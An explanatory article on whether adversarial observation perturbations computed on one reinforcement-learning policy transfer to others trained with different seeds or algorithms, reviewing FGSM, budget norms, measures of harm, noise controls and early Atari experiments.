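# Transfer of observation perturbations between reinforcement learning policies: algorithms, architectures and training runs

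## What does it mean for an observation perturbation to transfer between policies?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions to receive more reward. Suppose two neural networks have each learned the Atari game Pong this way, from separate starts. A researcher uses the first network to compute a very small change to the screen image, then shows the changed image to the second. The change has transferred if the second network moves its paddle the wrong way and misses the ball, even though the researcher never looked inside that network and the ball's path stayed the same.

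*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) includes images of the simpler case, in which a Pong network misses the ball after a perturbation computed from its own weights. Perturbations computed from separately trained networks also lowered the score, but by less. Researchers who work on transfer study whether separately trained networks share weaknesses, and what makes them share more or fewer.

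### Observation, action and return

In the set-up that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used for seven Atari games, an observation is a stack of the four most recent screens, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. That makes 28,224 numbers, which Huang and colleagues, who kept the format, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An action is one of the game's joystick moves. The reward is the change in the score, so in Pong a point won counts +1 and a point lost −1. An episode is one game from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. The network that Mnih and colleagues trained averaged 20 in Pong, against −20.4 for random play, which gives some idea of how far a return can fall. (Training algorithms usually work with a discounted return, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. Huang and colleagues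 report the plain sum.)

A policy is the trained network that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. An observation perturbation adds a small vector η to the observation x without changing the game itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence. The game's true state s produces x, the policy receives x + η and outputs an action, and the game moves on from s under that action. A perturbation can therefore do harm only by changing the action. The harm also depends on timing, since a wrong move that loses a point when the ball is arriving may have no effect when the ball is at the far side.

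The source policy is the one whose gradients are used to compute the perturbation η, and the target policy is the one that receives the perturbed observation x + η. When the two are the same network, η is a white-box perturbation, and the harm it causes serves as the reference for full effect. A perturbation transfers when it is computed on a different network from the target and lowers the target's return by more than random noise of the same size would. Only the target acts in the environment. At each step, the experimenter copies the target's current observation x into the source, computes η there, and passes x + η to the target.

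### How the policies learn

The four training algorithms that matter most here fall into two families. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates these families by what training optimises. DQN is a value-based method, which adjusts the network until its predictions of future reward fit the recorded rewards. A3C, TRPO and PPO are policy-based methods, which use gradient steps to adjust the action probabilities directly and increase the expected return.

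DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, has one output per action. Each output is an action value Q(x, a), the discounted return that the network predicts if the player takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(x, a) and r + γ max Q(x′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted best value at the next observation. The finished policy is deterministic because it always takes the action with the largest value, but Mnih and colleagues included 5% random actions when they measured scores. Training draws random samples of 32 from a replay memory, which held the million most recent frames in their experiments, so one update mixes experience from many earlier versions of the policy.

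Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Its network typically has shared layers that feed two outputs, a probability for each action and an estimate of the return still to come. The advantage is the difference between the rewards that follow an action and this estimate. The algorithm raises the action's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The resulting policy is stochastic, meaning that it samples actions according to their probabilities, and a bonus for spread-out probabilities keeps it from settling on one action too early. Several copies of the player run in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and each update uses only the last few steps of play rather than samples from a replay memory. The copies are in unrelated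 situations at any moment, so the samples are less correlated, and *Learning to Play* (2026) compares the steadying effect on training to that of replay.

TRPO, or trust region policy optimization, also trains a stochastic policy on fresh play, but in large batches. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights and no safe distance. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore put a limit on each update. The algorithm maximises the average of

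π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x) × advantage

while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and the new policy, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, below a fixed bound. Huang and colleagues set the bound at 0.01 and gathered 100,000 steps of play for every update.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced that constraint with a clipped objective, which is easier to program. PPO keeps the same ratio of new to old probability but clips it in the objective, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing the ratio further out brings no extra gain. PPO can therefore safely train on each new batch several times before discarding it, whereas the plain policy gradient allows one update per sample. PPO is otherwise similar to TRPO and A3C in that its policy is stochastic and it learns from its own recent play.

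Any of these differences might affect transfer. A DQN network predicts expected returns, so it must represent how good a state is even when all actions are about equally good. Action probabilities don't contain this information, though an A3C network with shared layers still needs it to estimate the state's value. A deterministic policy switches actions abruptly when one action's value overtakes another's, while a stochastic policy's action probabilities change gradually. Whether a network trains on old or fresh data affects which states it learns most about. Only experiments can show how much these differences affect transfer.

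### Computing a perturbation from a gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from the simplest model there is, a weighted sum g(x) = w · x. Adding η changes the output by w · η, which is the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. Suppose that no input value may change by more than ε, the budget. Each product is then largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so the best perturbation is

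η = ε · sign(w)

and the output rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, that is εmn. The budget per input stays the same however many inputs there are, while the effect grows in proportion to their number.

Suppose a linear model takes an Atari observation as input and, for simplicity, all 28,224 of its weights have the same absolute size m. With ε = 0.001, a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the aligned perturbation moves the output by about 28m. Random noise of the same size, in which the signs of η are random, typically moves it by εm√n, or about 0.17m, which is 168 times less, because most of the contributions cancel.

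For a network with weights θ, the method puts a linear approximation in place of the network. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when the output for x fits the label y badly. Near x, the loss changes by roughly ∇ₓJ · η, where ∇ₓJ is the input gradient, the vector that gives the change in the loss for a small change in each input value. The input gradient now plays the part of w:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

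Computing the perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The formula is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 to raise a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s.

In deep networks, the linear approximation may fail before the perturbation reaches its full size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough for this not to matter much. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption on image classifiers and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This is a serious objection to linearity as an explanation of why the perturbations exist, but less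 of an objection to using FGSM to generate them. Huang and colleagues chose FGSM because it takes little compute, accepting that a more intensive search might find more harmful perturbations.

A policy at play has no correct label, because nobody has marked the right move for each screen. Huang and colleagues let the policy supply its own. They assume that it plays well, take the action â to which it gives the most weight, and treat that as the answer. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution with all its weight on â, which comes to

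J = −log π(â | x)

Raising J weakens the policy's preference for its top-ranked action. The formula contains no reward and does not single out a particularly bad alternative, so the goal of FGSM is to change the action at one time step. A lower return is a side effect, which is likely if the policy mostly preferred good actions.

In a transfer test, both the gradient and the label come from the source policy. If the source and target prefer the same action, then to a first approximation the perturbation raises the target's loss at each input entry where the two policies' gradients have the same sign, and lowers it where the signs differ. A white-box perturbation matches the sign of the target's gradient at every entry. One from an unrelated source would match about half the signs and raise the loss little more than noise would.

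### Why DQN needs a softmax

TRPO and A3C output action probabilities, so the loss above applies to them directly. DQN outputs action values and picks the action with the largest one. As a distribution, its policy puts probability 1 on that action and 0 on the others. This distribution changes only where actions tie for the largest value, and it changes abruptly there, so the loss has zero input gradient at almost every observation.

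Huang and colleagues got round this by passing the action values through a softmax, which gives action a the probability exp Q(x, a) divided by the sum of exp Q(x, b) over all actions b. Suppose a Pong network rates up at 2.0, staying put at 1.9 and down at 0.5. The bare policy goes up with certainty. The softmax gives the three actions probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, and now any shift in the values shows in the loss. Its input gradient works out as

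∇ₓJ = Σ p(b) · [∇ₓQ(x, b) − ∇ₓQ(x, â)]

where the sum runs over the rival actions b and p(b) is the softmax probability of each. The perturbation thus raises the rivals' values relative to that of the preferred action, and the strongest rival, here staying put, has the most say in the direction. The softmax serves only to compute the perturbation. When the DQN policy plays, it still takes the action with the largest value.

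### Three ways to measure the budget

FGSM in its original form limits the largest change to any single input value, which mathematicians call the l-infinity norm of η. Huang and colleagues also limited the l2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of η, and the l1 norm, the sum of its absolute changes. To put the three on a common scale, they took a vector in which every one of the d entries equals ε and used its norm as the limit in each case. Writing g for the input gradient, this gives:

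| Norm | Limit | Perturbation | With ε = 0.001 on an Atari observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | ε | ε · sign(g) | Every value shifts by 0.001 |
| l2 | ε√d | ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂ | Total length 0.168, shared out in proportion to the gradient |
| l1 | εd | Push the values with the largest gradient entries to their maximum or minimum until the budget runs out | Total change 28.2, enough to turn about 28 values from black to white |

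For the same ε, the set of permitted perturbations grows from row to row, because every perturbation that satisfies the l-infinity limit also satisfies the l2 limit, and every one that satisfies the l2 limit also satisfies the l1 limit. An l-infinity perturbation of this size is invisible, whereas an l1 perturbation makes a few strong marks. In one of the Pong images that Huang and colleagues printed, the l1 perturbation added a false ball below the real one.

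### How source and target can differ

Transfer experiments assume that whoever computes the perturbation can train a source policy on the same task and alter the target's observations, but does not know the target's weights. Huang and colleagues considered two cases. In the first, the person knows the target's training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, but not the random initial weights. In the second, harder case, the person does not know the algorithm or its settings either. Schott and colleagues describe another approach, in which the person watches the target act and trains a surrogate to approximate it. A perturbation computed on the surrogate may well work on the target, but its success would depend partly on how closely the surrogate matches the target, so it would be a poor guide to what independently trained policies have in common.

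In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered transfer in image classifiers. Perturbations made for one network often fooled others that had different layers, started from different initial weights or were trained on a separate set of images.

Two reinforcement learning policies can differ in training run, architecture or algorithm. They differ only in training run if the same algorithm trained the same kind of network from two random seeds. They differ in architecture if, for instance, one network has more layers or a memory of earlier observations. They differ in algorithm if, say, DQN trained one and TRPO the other. A new architecture or algorithm always requires a new training run, so one has to know how a change of seed affects transfer before one can tell how a change of algorithm does. Experimenters can, however, keep the architecture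 the same when they change the algorithm. Huang and colleagues gave all their policies the layout of the 2013 DQN, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 units, so their comparison between algorithms is not also a comparison between architectures.

A new seed can change more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. In supervised learning, the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, but the examples themselves stay the same. A reinforcement learning policy collects its own examples. Mnih and colleagues illustrate this in their 2013 DQN paper. If a network rates moving left as the best action, its next training samples will come mostly from the left side of the screen. If a small update then makes moving right the best action, the samples will shift to the right too. The paper also notes that small changes to a policy's weights can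 greatly change which states the policy visits. Two runs that start from slightly different weights can therefore play differently early on, learn from different situations, and drift further apart.

Replay reduces these swings within a single run because it averages over many past versions of the policy. It doesn't make separate runs more similar, since each run's memory holds only what its own policy has encountered. Huang and colleagues therefore reasoned that policies for the same task might differ considerably, even in the features they extract from the screen, and that perturbations might fail to transfer between them, although they were known to transfer between image classifiers.

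An experiment can separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained a second Q-network for Pong on the same stored experience as the first. The networks still ended up with different weights because their starting weights and training were random. Behzadan and Munir computed perturbations on the first network for 100 of the stored observations, and more than 70% of these perturbations also affected the second. But both networks had learned from the same games. With a full change of seed, each policy would have learned from its own games, and there is less reason to expect two such policies to respond to the same perturbations.

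## How is transfer measured, and what can mislead the measurement?

Behzadan and Munir's figure of more than 70% is the share of perturbations that transferred to the second Pong network. It does not measure how many points that network would have lost in a game. Researchers have used both kinds of measurement, and the results can differ for the same policies.

### Three measures of harm

The simplest measure of transfer is the fraction of generated perturbed observations that change the target's action. The experimenter shows the target each observation with and without the perturbation and counts how often its action differs. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) define transferability this way in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*.

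Counting changed actions takes care when the policy is stochastic, because two actions sampled at the same observation can differ without any perturbation. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) maps the decisions of an A3C policy by sampling seven actions for each input and keeping the most common one. The source of the observations also matters, because stored observations from unperturbed play cover the situations the target normally meets, while a target under constant perturbation soon drifts into others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) addresses this by recording, at each step of a perturbed episode, both the action the policy takes and the action it would have taken at that step without the perturbation.

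A second measure is the fall in return, meaning the clean return minus the return when the target plays on perturbed observations. It measures the harm itself, but it is hard to compare across games. Twenty points is about half the scale in Pong and very little in Space Invaders, where scores run into the hundreds. Korkmaz therefore divides the fall by the largest fall possible:

impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − worst possible score)

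The worst possible score is the one the agent gets by choosing the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means no harm, and an impact of 1 means the agent gets that worst score. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the worst score is −21. A policy whose score falls from 20 to −1 has an impact of 21/41, or 0.51.

### Why the measures disagree

A perturbation may change the policy's action without affecting the game. Pong has six joystick actions, but Kos and Song checked them by hand and found that each one either moves the paddle up, moves it down or does nothing. A perturbation that switches the policy from one "up" action to the other raises the share of changed actions without changing the paddle's path.

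Even a real change in a policy's actions often reduces its reward only slightly. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, ranked game states by how much the policy's choice mattered there, then replaced its choices in the low-ranked states with "repeat the previous action". In Pong, the policy kept 90% of its reward while making its own choice in only 42% of steps. Fewer than 58% of its actions really changed, because the policy would sometimes have repeated the previous action anyway. When the replaced states were picked at random, it had to make its own choice in 78% of steps to keep as much reward. The loss therefore depends heavily on which actions change, as well as on how many. Pong may be unusually tolerant of such changes. In Atlantis and StarGunner, the policy had to make its own choice in 99% of steps, although this may partly reflect how coarsely the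 ranking method described those games.

A few perturbations at the right moments can make a policy lose the episode. Kos and Song applied FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.001 to every tenth frame of Pong, about 125 times per episode, and did little damage. They then applied them only when the policy's estimate of future reward was above a threshold, which tends to happen when it is about to win a point. This took about 120 perturbations per episode and did far more damage.

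In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations transferred when measured by the target's actions but barely transferred when measured by its return. They trained a network to predict a target's next actions from observations of its play, computed perturbations on that network, and tested them on agents trained with DQN, A2C (a synchronous relative of A3C) and Rainbow (an extended DQN). FGSM and PGD, which repeats FGSM in small steps, both changed the target's action more often than Gaussian noise of the same size, but the noise reduced the agents' returns by about as much.

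Random noise is hard to beat in Cartpole because the observation has only four numbers. In the linear model, an aligned perturbation's advantage over random noise is only twofold there, compared with 168-fold for an Atari observation. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhao and colleagues also saw little difference between their perturbations and noise in Pong and Space Invaders. Another likely reason is that they computed the perturbations on an imitation of the target, which they note becomes less accurate once the target reaches unfamiliar states.

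The return must be the main measure for any claim about harm. Korkmaz argues that, without correct labels, there is no prior reason to think a changed action is a worse one. Korkmaz therefore defines a high-sensitivity direction as a fixed direction in input space along which small shifts sharply lower the return, while random shifts of equal size do not. The share of changed actions can still help explain why a return fell or didn't.

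### The transfer ratio

A fall of 21 points in Pong could be weak or strong transfer, depending on what the target's own gradients could have done and what noise would have done. The transfer ratio takes both into account. It is the harm from the transferred perturbation divided by the harm from a white-box one, after subtracting the harm from noise from each. The clean return then cancels out, which leaves

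transfer ratio = (noise return − transferred return) / (noise return − white-box return)

In an invented example, a Pong policy scores 20 with unperturbed observations, 19 under random noise, −20 under a white-box perturbation and −1 under a perturbation computed from another policy. Noise lowers the score by 1 point, the white-box perturbation by 40 and the transferred one by 21. With the noise drop subtracted from each, the ratio of the transferred drop to the white-box drop is (21 − 1) / (40 − 1) = 20/39, or about 0.51.

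Korkmaz's impact for the same fall in score is also 0.51, but it matches the transfer ratio only because noise barely lowers this policy's score and the white-box perturbation brings it close to the minimum. If noise alone had lowered the score to 3, the impact would still be 0.51, but the transfer ratio would be 4/23, or 0.17.

A ratio of 0 means that the transferred perturbation is no worse than noise, and a ratio of 1 means that it matches the white-box perturbation. The ratio can exceed 1 because white-box FGSM does not minimise the return. In JamesBond, for example, Korkmaz found that one fixed direction did more harm than a new perturbation at every state, because it kept pushing the agent towards the same bad action. The ratio is also unreliable when white-box perturbations do little more harm than noise. If the return is 19 under noise and 17 under the white-box perturbation, a chance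 difference of one point in the transferred return changes the ratio by 0.5. Papers should therefore always report the returns alongside the ratio.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, use a similar name, "transferable ratio", for a different measure. Working with simulated robots, they take the perturbations that make one policy fail and report the share that also make another fail. This ratio is 100% by definition when source and target are the same, and they subtract nothing for noise. They also shift the robot's actual state, which is related to but different from shifting what it observes.

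### The noise control

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why the noise term is needed. Before testing transfer, they added small uniform random noise to the screens of ordinary DQN and PPO agents in Atari games, and the agents' scores dropped considerably. They attribute the drop to narrow training data. Atari frames lack the grain, occlusion and changing light of photographs, so a network has no reason to learn to ignore them. If an agent fails under random noise, its failure under a perturbation from another policy is not evidence that the two policies share a weakness.

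Random noise alone can harm an agent, so Inkawhich and colleagues trained their agents with noise and tested transfer only on those agents. The agents kept most of their normal performance. But training with noise also alters what the experiment measures. Kos and Song retrained a Pong agent on noisy frames, and it became more resistant to FGSM as well. Results for noise-trained agents therefore can't be compared directly with those of Huang and colleagues, who trained theirs on ordinary frames. Experimenters can instead use ordinary agents and subtract the harm done by noise alone, provided that noise doesn't ruin the agents' performance completely.

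Agents differ so much in how much noise they tolerate that each target needs its own noise test. Kos and Song's original A3C agent played almost normally with noise of up to 0.02 per pixel and very badly at 0.05 and above, while far smaller FGSM perturbations defeated it. The DQN Pong agent of Zhao and colleagues broke down at an l2 norm of 0.8, and noise was about as effective as the computed perturbations. Spread over the single 84 by 84 frame perturbed, that norm is about 0.01 per pixel, which is about the average strength of the noise that Kos and Song's agent tolerated.

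Huang and colleagues do not report a control with random noise. The omission probably matters little at a budget of 0.001, since Kos and Song's agent withstood noise twenty times as large. It matters more at larger budgets, because more of the harm could come from disturbance of any kind.

The noise must also match the perturbation in size. FGSM moves every input value by the full ε. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has the same maximum, but its l2 norm is smaller by a factor of √3 because most values move by less. Moving every value by exactly ε with a random sign is a closer match, since it keeps the l-infinity and l2 norms of FGSM and removes only the alignment with the gradient. Korkmaz uses Gaussian noise scaled to the l2 norm of the perturbation. Kos and Song drew their noise from between 0 and a maximum, so it also brightened the whole frame, which may have caused some of the harm at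 high noise levels.

### Other ways to be misled

Some targets are fragile to any perturbation. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains partly on imagined play. Averaged over ten simulated control tasks and a range of perturbation budgets, random noise lowered the score of one version, Dreamer-Pro, by about 30% from its clean score, and those of the other three by between 12% and 16%. Almost any source would appear to transfer well to Dreamer-Pro if one looked only at its score. Subtracting the loss caused by random noise helps, but a target might withstand noise and still be weak against any perturbation with some structure. Trying many sources on the same target would expose this weakness. If they all do great harm, the target's general weakness explains the harm better than its similarity to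 any one source.

Large perturbation budgets make differences in transfer hard to see, because once the perturbation is strong enough, every source drives the target to its lowest score and all the transfer ratios come out near 1. Korkmaz's Pong results are close to this limit, with impacts at or just below 1.0 for every kind of computed perturbation. Very small budgets have the same problem, because even white-box perturbations then have no effect. Studies also choose their budgets by very different rules, so they measure transfer under quite different conditions. Korkmaz picks a budget at which Gaussian noise has no significant effect, while Xiong and colleagues raise theirs in small steps until random perturbations have made every policy for a given robot fail at least once.

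Testing a range of budgets avoids having to choose one, but averaging over the range can bring the problem back. Zhang and colleagues report a "Transfer Drop", which is 1 minus the average score over budgets from 0 to 0.16, with scores divided by a perfect score of 1,000. Three quarters of that range lies above 0.04, so the average mostly reflects the larger budgets. They also divide by 1,000 rather than by the agent's clean score, so an agent with a clean score of 859 would show a drop of 0.14 without any perturbation. It is safer to show the return at each budget and compare sources where the white-box curve is still falling.

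A study with only one trained policy per algorithm also can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training run. Xiong and colleagues took ready-made policies from a public collection, one for each algorithm and robot, so any two policies for the same robot differ in both algorithm and training run. If perturbations transfer poorly from the PPO policy to the TRPO policy, they might transfer just as poorly between two PPO policies trained from different seeds. Running more episodes can't settle this, because it only measures transfer between the same two policies more precisely.

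Selection by score can also distort the comparison. Huang and colleagues trained five policies for each game and algorithm, kept those within 80% of the best score, and used at most three. This rule excludes policies that never learned the game, which have little return to lose and whose preferred actions make poor labels for FGSM. But high-scoring policies may have learned similar strategies, so transfer among them could be stronger than among typical runs. In Cartpole, Pouget and colleagues found that a strong and a weak policy chose the same action in 80% of cases among the most important tenth of states. If weak policies share most of the critical decisions, excluding them may have less effect on measured transfer, but this was a preliminary check in one simple task. Selection can also leave too few policies. In Huang and colleagues' study, only one A3C policy for Seaquest met the standard,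 so there was no second policy to use as a source for transfer between seeds.

Finally, returns vary from one episode to the next. Huang, Inkawhich, Korkmaz and their colleagues all averaged over ten episodes. Zhao and colleagues used 20 runs and still found large variation, which they attribute to the agent's situation when the perturbations begin, since an agent far from any hazard is harder to make fail. If the transferred return in the Pong example has a standard deviation of 10 points (again an invented figure), the average of ten episodes has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the transfer ratio has a standard error of about 0.08. Ratios of 0.5 and 0.4 would then be hard to distinguish. Averaging over 40 episodes would halve the error.

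### A design that avoids these traps

The remedy is to train several policies with each algorithm and test every policy as a source against every policy as a target, which gives a source-by-target matrix. The example below is for Pong, with two seeds each of DQN and PPO. Its entries are invented returns at one budget, and each column corresponds to one target.

| Perturbation | DQN, seed 1 | DQN, seed 2 | PPO, seed 1 | PPO, seed 2 |
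|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Random noise | 19 | 19 | 19 | 3 |
| From DQN, seed 1 | −20 | −1 | 9 | −2 |
| From DQN, seed 2 | −3 | −20 | 7 | −3 |
| From PPO, seed 1 | 8 | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| From PPO, seed 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | −20 |

The four entries of −20 are the white-box results. The perturbation from the first DQN policy transfers better to the second DQN policy, with a transfer ratio of 0.51, than to the second PPO policy, with a ratio of 0.22. The returns alone, −1 for DQN and −2 for PPO, don't show this difference because noise already reduces the second PPO policy's return to 3. Averaged over the whole matrix, the ratio is 0.53 between seeds of the same algorithm and 0.26 between algorithms. The difference between these averages is the effect of the algorithm, and computing it requires at least two seeds of the same algorithm.

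Two seeds are enough to show the layout but too few to support a conclusion, because the twelve transfer results above come from four training runs, and one odd policy affects half of them, as a source or target. Statistical uncertainty should therefore be calculated across training runs, not pairs or episodes.

Existing studies have different parts of this design. Huang and colleagues tried all combinations of their selected policies over a range of budgets and included white-box results for comparison, but not noise. Zhang and colleagues used six budgets and averaged over 20 evaluation runs, but their transfer matrix covers one task and omits the white-box entries. They found an average Transfer Drop of about 0.77 with one Dreamer version as the source and 0.55 with another, but without the white-box entries, readers can't tell how much of the full effect either figure represents. *Towards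 Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) describes the best arrangement of seeds, with five independently trained agents for each of two algorithms, each tested on perturbations made for the other four, and a random control. Those perturbations change the environment's starting state, so the test would have to be repeated with perturbed observations.

The amount of computation required helps explain the omissions. Three algorithms with five seeds each make 15 policies and 225 source-target pairs, of which 15 are white-box, 60 are between seeds and 150 are between algorithms. Testing each pair at five budgets, with 20 episodes per budget, takes 22,500 episodes for a single game, before any noise control. Huang and colleagues needed about two days to train each policy, so training 15 would take roughly a month on one machine. A researcher without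 the computing time for this would do better to leave out an algorithm than to use only one seed for each, because with single seeds, more testing can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training run.

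## What did the first Atari experiments find?

In early 2017, two groups tested whether perturbations transfer between policies that play video games. Huang and colleagues ran the larger study, with four Atari games and three training algorithms, and measured how much the perturbations lowered the score. Behzadan and Munir used a custom version of Pong and counted the perturbations that affected a second network. Both groups found transfer, and Huang and colleagues found that it was weaker when the source and target policies were trained with different algorithms.

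### Four games, three algorithms and one network

Huang and colleagues chose Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders to cover a range of situations. A Pong player follows one ball and one opponent, while a player of Chopper Command or Space Invaders faces several enemies at once. For each game, they trained policies with DQN, TRPO and A3C. They could not include PPO, which Schulman and colleagues published later that year.

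All the policies used the network that Mnih and colleagues had designed for DQN, and only its outputs depended on the algorithm. The first layer passes 16 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, over the four stacked frames in steps of four pixels. The second passes 32 filters of 4 by 4 over the result in steps of two, and a fully connected layer of 256 units combines what the filters detect. The network has about 676,000 weights before the output layer, 98% of them in the fully connected layer, so two training runs could arrive at similar filters and still combine them very differently. Because the study used only this network, it can't show whether a perturbation would also harm a deeper network or one with a memory of earlier observations.

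TRPO and A3C each trained for 200 million steps, TRPO in 2,000 iterations of 100,000 steps and A3C in 200 iterations of a million. For DQN, Huang and colleagues give only the training time, two days. DQN probably trained for fewer steps than the other two, because reaching 200 million in two days would have required almost 1,200 steps a second. This may partly explain any difference between DQN and the others.

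For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues used at most three of their five trained policies, chosen by score over the last ten training iterations. They computed perturbations under three conditions:

| Condition | What source and target share | Source-target pairs per game |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, because they are the same network | 9 |
| Transfer across policies | Game, network layout, algorithm and settings | 18 |
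| Transfer across algorithms | Game and network layout | 54 |

The counts assume three policies from each algorithm. Only one A3C policy was good enough in Seaquest, so that game had at most 7 white-box pairs, 12 pairs within an algorithm and 30 between algorithms.

Even in transfer across algorithms, the source and target policies had the same network layout and input format, and both repeated each action for four frames. Someone who knew nothing about the target would have to guess all of these and would probably see weaker transfer. But keeping them fixed was better for isolating the effect of the algorithm.

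### How much harm white-box perturbations did

Huang and colleagues found that white-box perturbations significantly lowered the return in all four games and for all three algorithms. In many cases, perturbations with an l-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more.

Losing half the return is a larger share of the possible loss in some games than in others. A Space Invaders score can't fall below zero, so a policy that loses half its score has lost half of what it could lose. In Pong, where scores can be negative, a fall from 20 to 10 is only about a quarter of the possible fall.

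A change of 0.001 is also too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record, so rounding the perturbed observation to 8 bits restores the original. The perturbation reaches the network only because the network's input has higher precision. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but nobody could reproduce it by changing the picture on an ordinary 8-bit screen.

DQN policies were the most fragile, especially under l-infinity perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One plausible reason is that a DQN policy is deterministic, so once a perturbation makes another action rank highest, the policy takes that action every time. TRPO and A3C policies sample their actions, so if a perturbation lowers the probability of a good action from 0.9 to 0.4, the policy still takes it 40% of the time.

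Less training could also make a policy more fragile. Behzadan and Munir tested their Pong network at regular intervals during training, using FGSM with a fixed perturbation budget. The share of perturbations that changed the network's action fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 further observations. If Atari policies also become less fragile as they train, DQN's shorter training run may partly explain its fragility.

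In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) compared DQN and A3C policies on five Atari games, three of which Huang and colleagues had also used. They found the DQN policy more vulnerable in most games, but not in Pong. Unlike FGSM, their method searched for a small change that would make the policy prefer its lowest-ranked action. They also took the DQN and A3C network designs from different papers, so the architecture may have affected the comparison. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), a survey of the field, describes these results as agreeing with those of Huang and colleagues. However, the Pong results conflict, because Pong is one of the three games in which Huang and colleagues found DQN especially weak.

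Lin and colleagues suggest that A3C policies are more robust because they play the games better. The study by Huang and colleagues can't rule this out, because their selection rule compares each policy with the best one from the same algorithm and so doesn't equalise skill between algorithms.

Kos and Song's results are evidence that policies with smaller inputs are also fragile to white-box attacks. Their A3C policy for Pong saw a single frame of 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 values, a sixteenth of the input that Huang and colleagues used. In the linear model, an aligned perturbation would have a 42-fold advantage over noise at this size, down from 168-fold, but FGSM with a budget of 0.001 was still effective.

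Kos and Song also found that computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame, and reusing it for the frames in between, did as much harm as computing one at every frame. A perturbation therefore doesn't have to fit the current frame exactly. This gives some reason to expect transfer, because the source policy's gradient is also only an approximation to the target's. However, an older gradient from the same network may be a much better approximation than a current gradient from another network.

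### Transfer to a new seed and to a new algorithm

Huang and colleagues found that white-box perturbations lowered the return most. Perturbations from another policy trained with the same algorithm lowered it less, and those from a policy trained with a different algorithm lowered it least. Even this last group significantly lowered the return in most games, especially at larger perturbation budgets.

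The order of the three conditions is fairly trustworthy because Huang and colleagues compare them separately for each target algorithm. DQN targets are more fragile than A3C targets, so if they had compared transfer between two DQN policies with transfer from DQN to A3C, the first would probably have looked stronger for that reason alone.

The lack of a random-noise control doesn't change the order of the three conditions either. For a given target and budget, random noise reduces return by the same average amount whichever source is being tested, so subtracting that amount from the harm in each condition leaves the order unchanged.

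The missing noise control is a bigger problem for judging how much perturbations transfer between algorithms, because these perturbations did most harm at larger budgets, where noise could account for part of the loss. Transfer ratios would correct for this, but calculating them requires the return under noise. Huang and colleagues present their results as curves of return against budget and describe the pattern in words. Their study therefore supports a ranking of the three conditions, but not an estimate of what fraction of the white-box effect remains when the algorithm changes.

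They summarize the ranking by saying that the less a person knows about the target, the less harmful the perturbations are. Knowing the target's algorithm helps only because it lets the person train a source policy that responds more like the target. The ranking is evidence that two policies trained with the same algorithm tend to share more weaknesses than two trained with different algorithms, at least when they have the same network layout.

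The evidence about algorithm families is weaker, because Huang and colleagues group all sources trained with a different algorithm from the target into one condition. For an A3C target, that condition includes both DQN and TRPO policies. TRPO and A3C are both policy-gradient methods, so transfer between them is across algorithms but within a family. The sources in this condition all come from the other family only when the target is a DQN policy.

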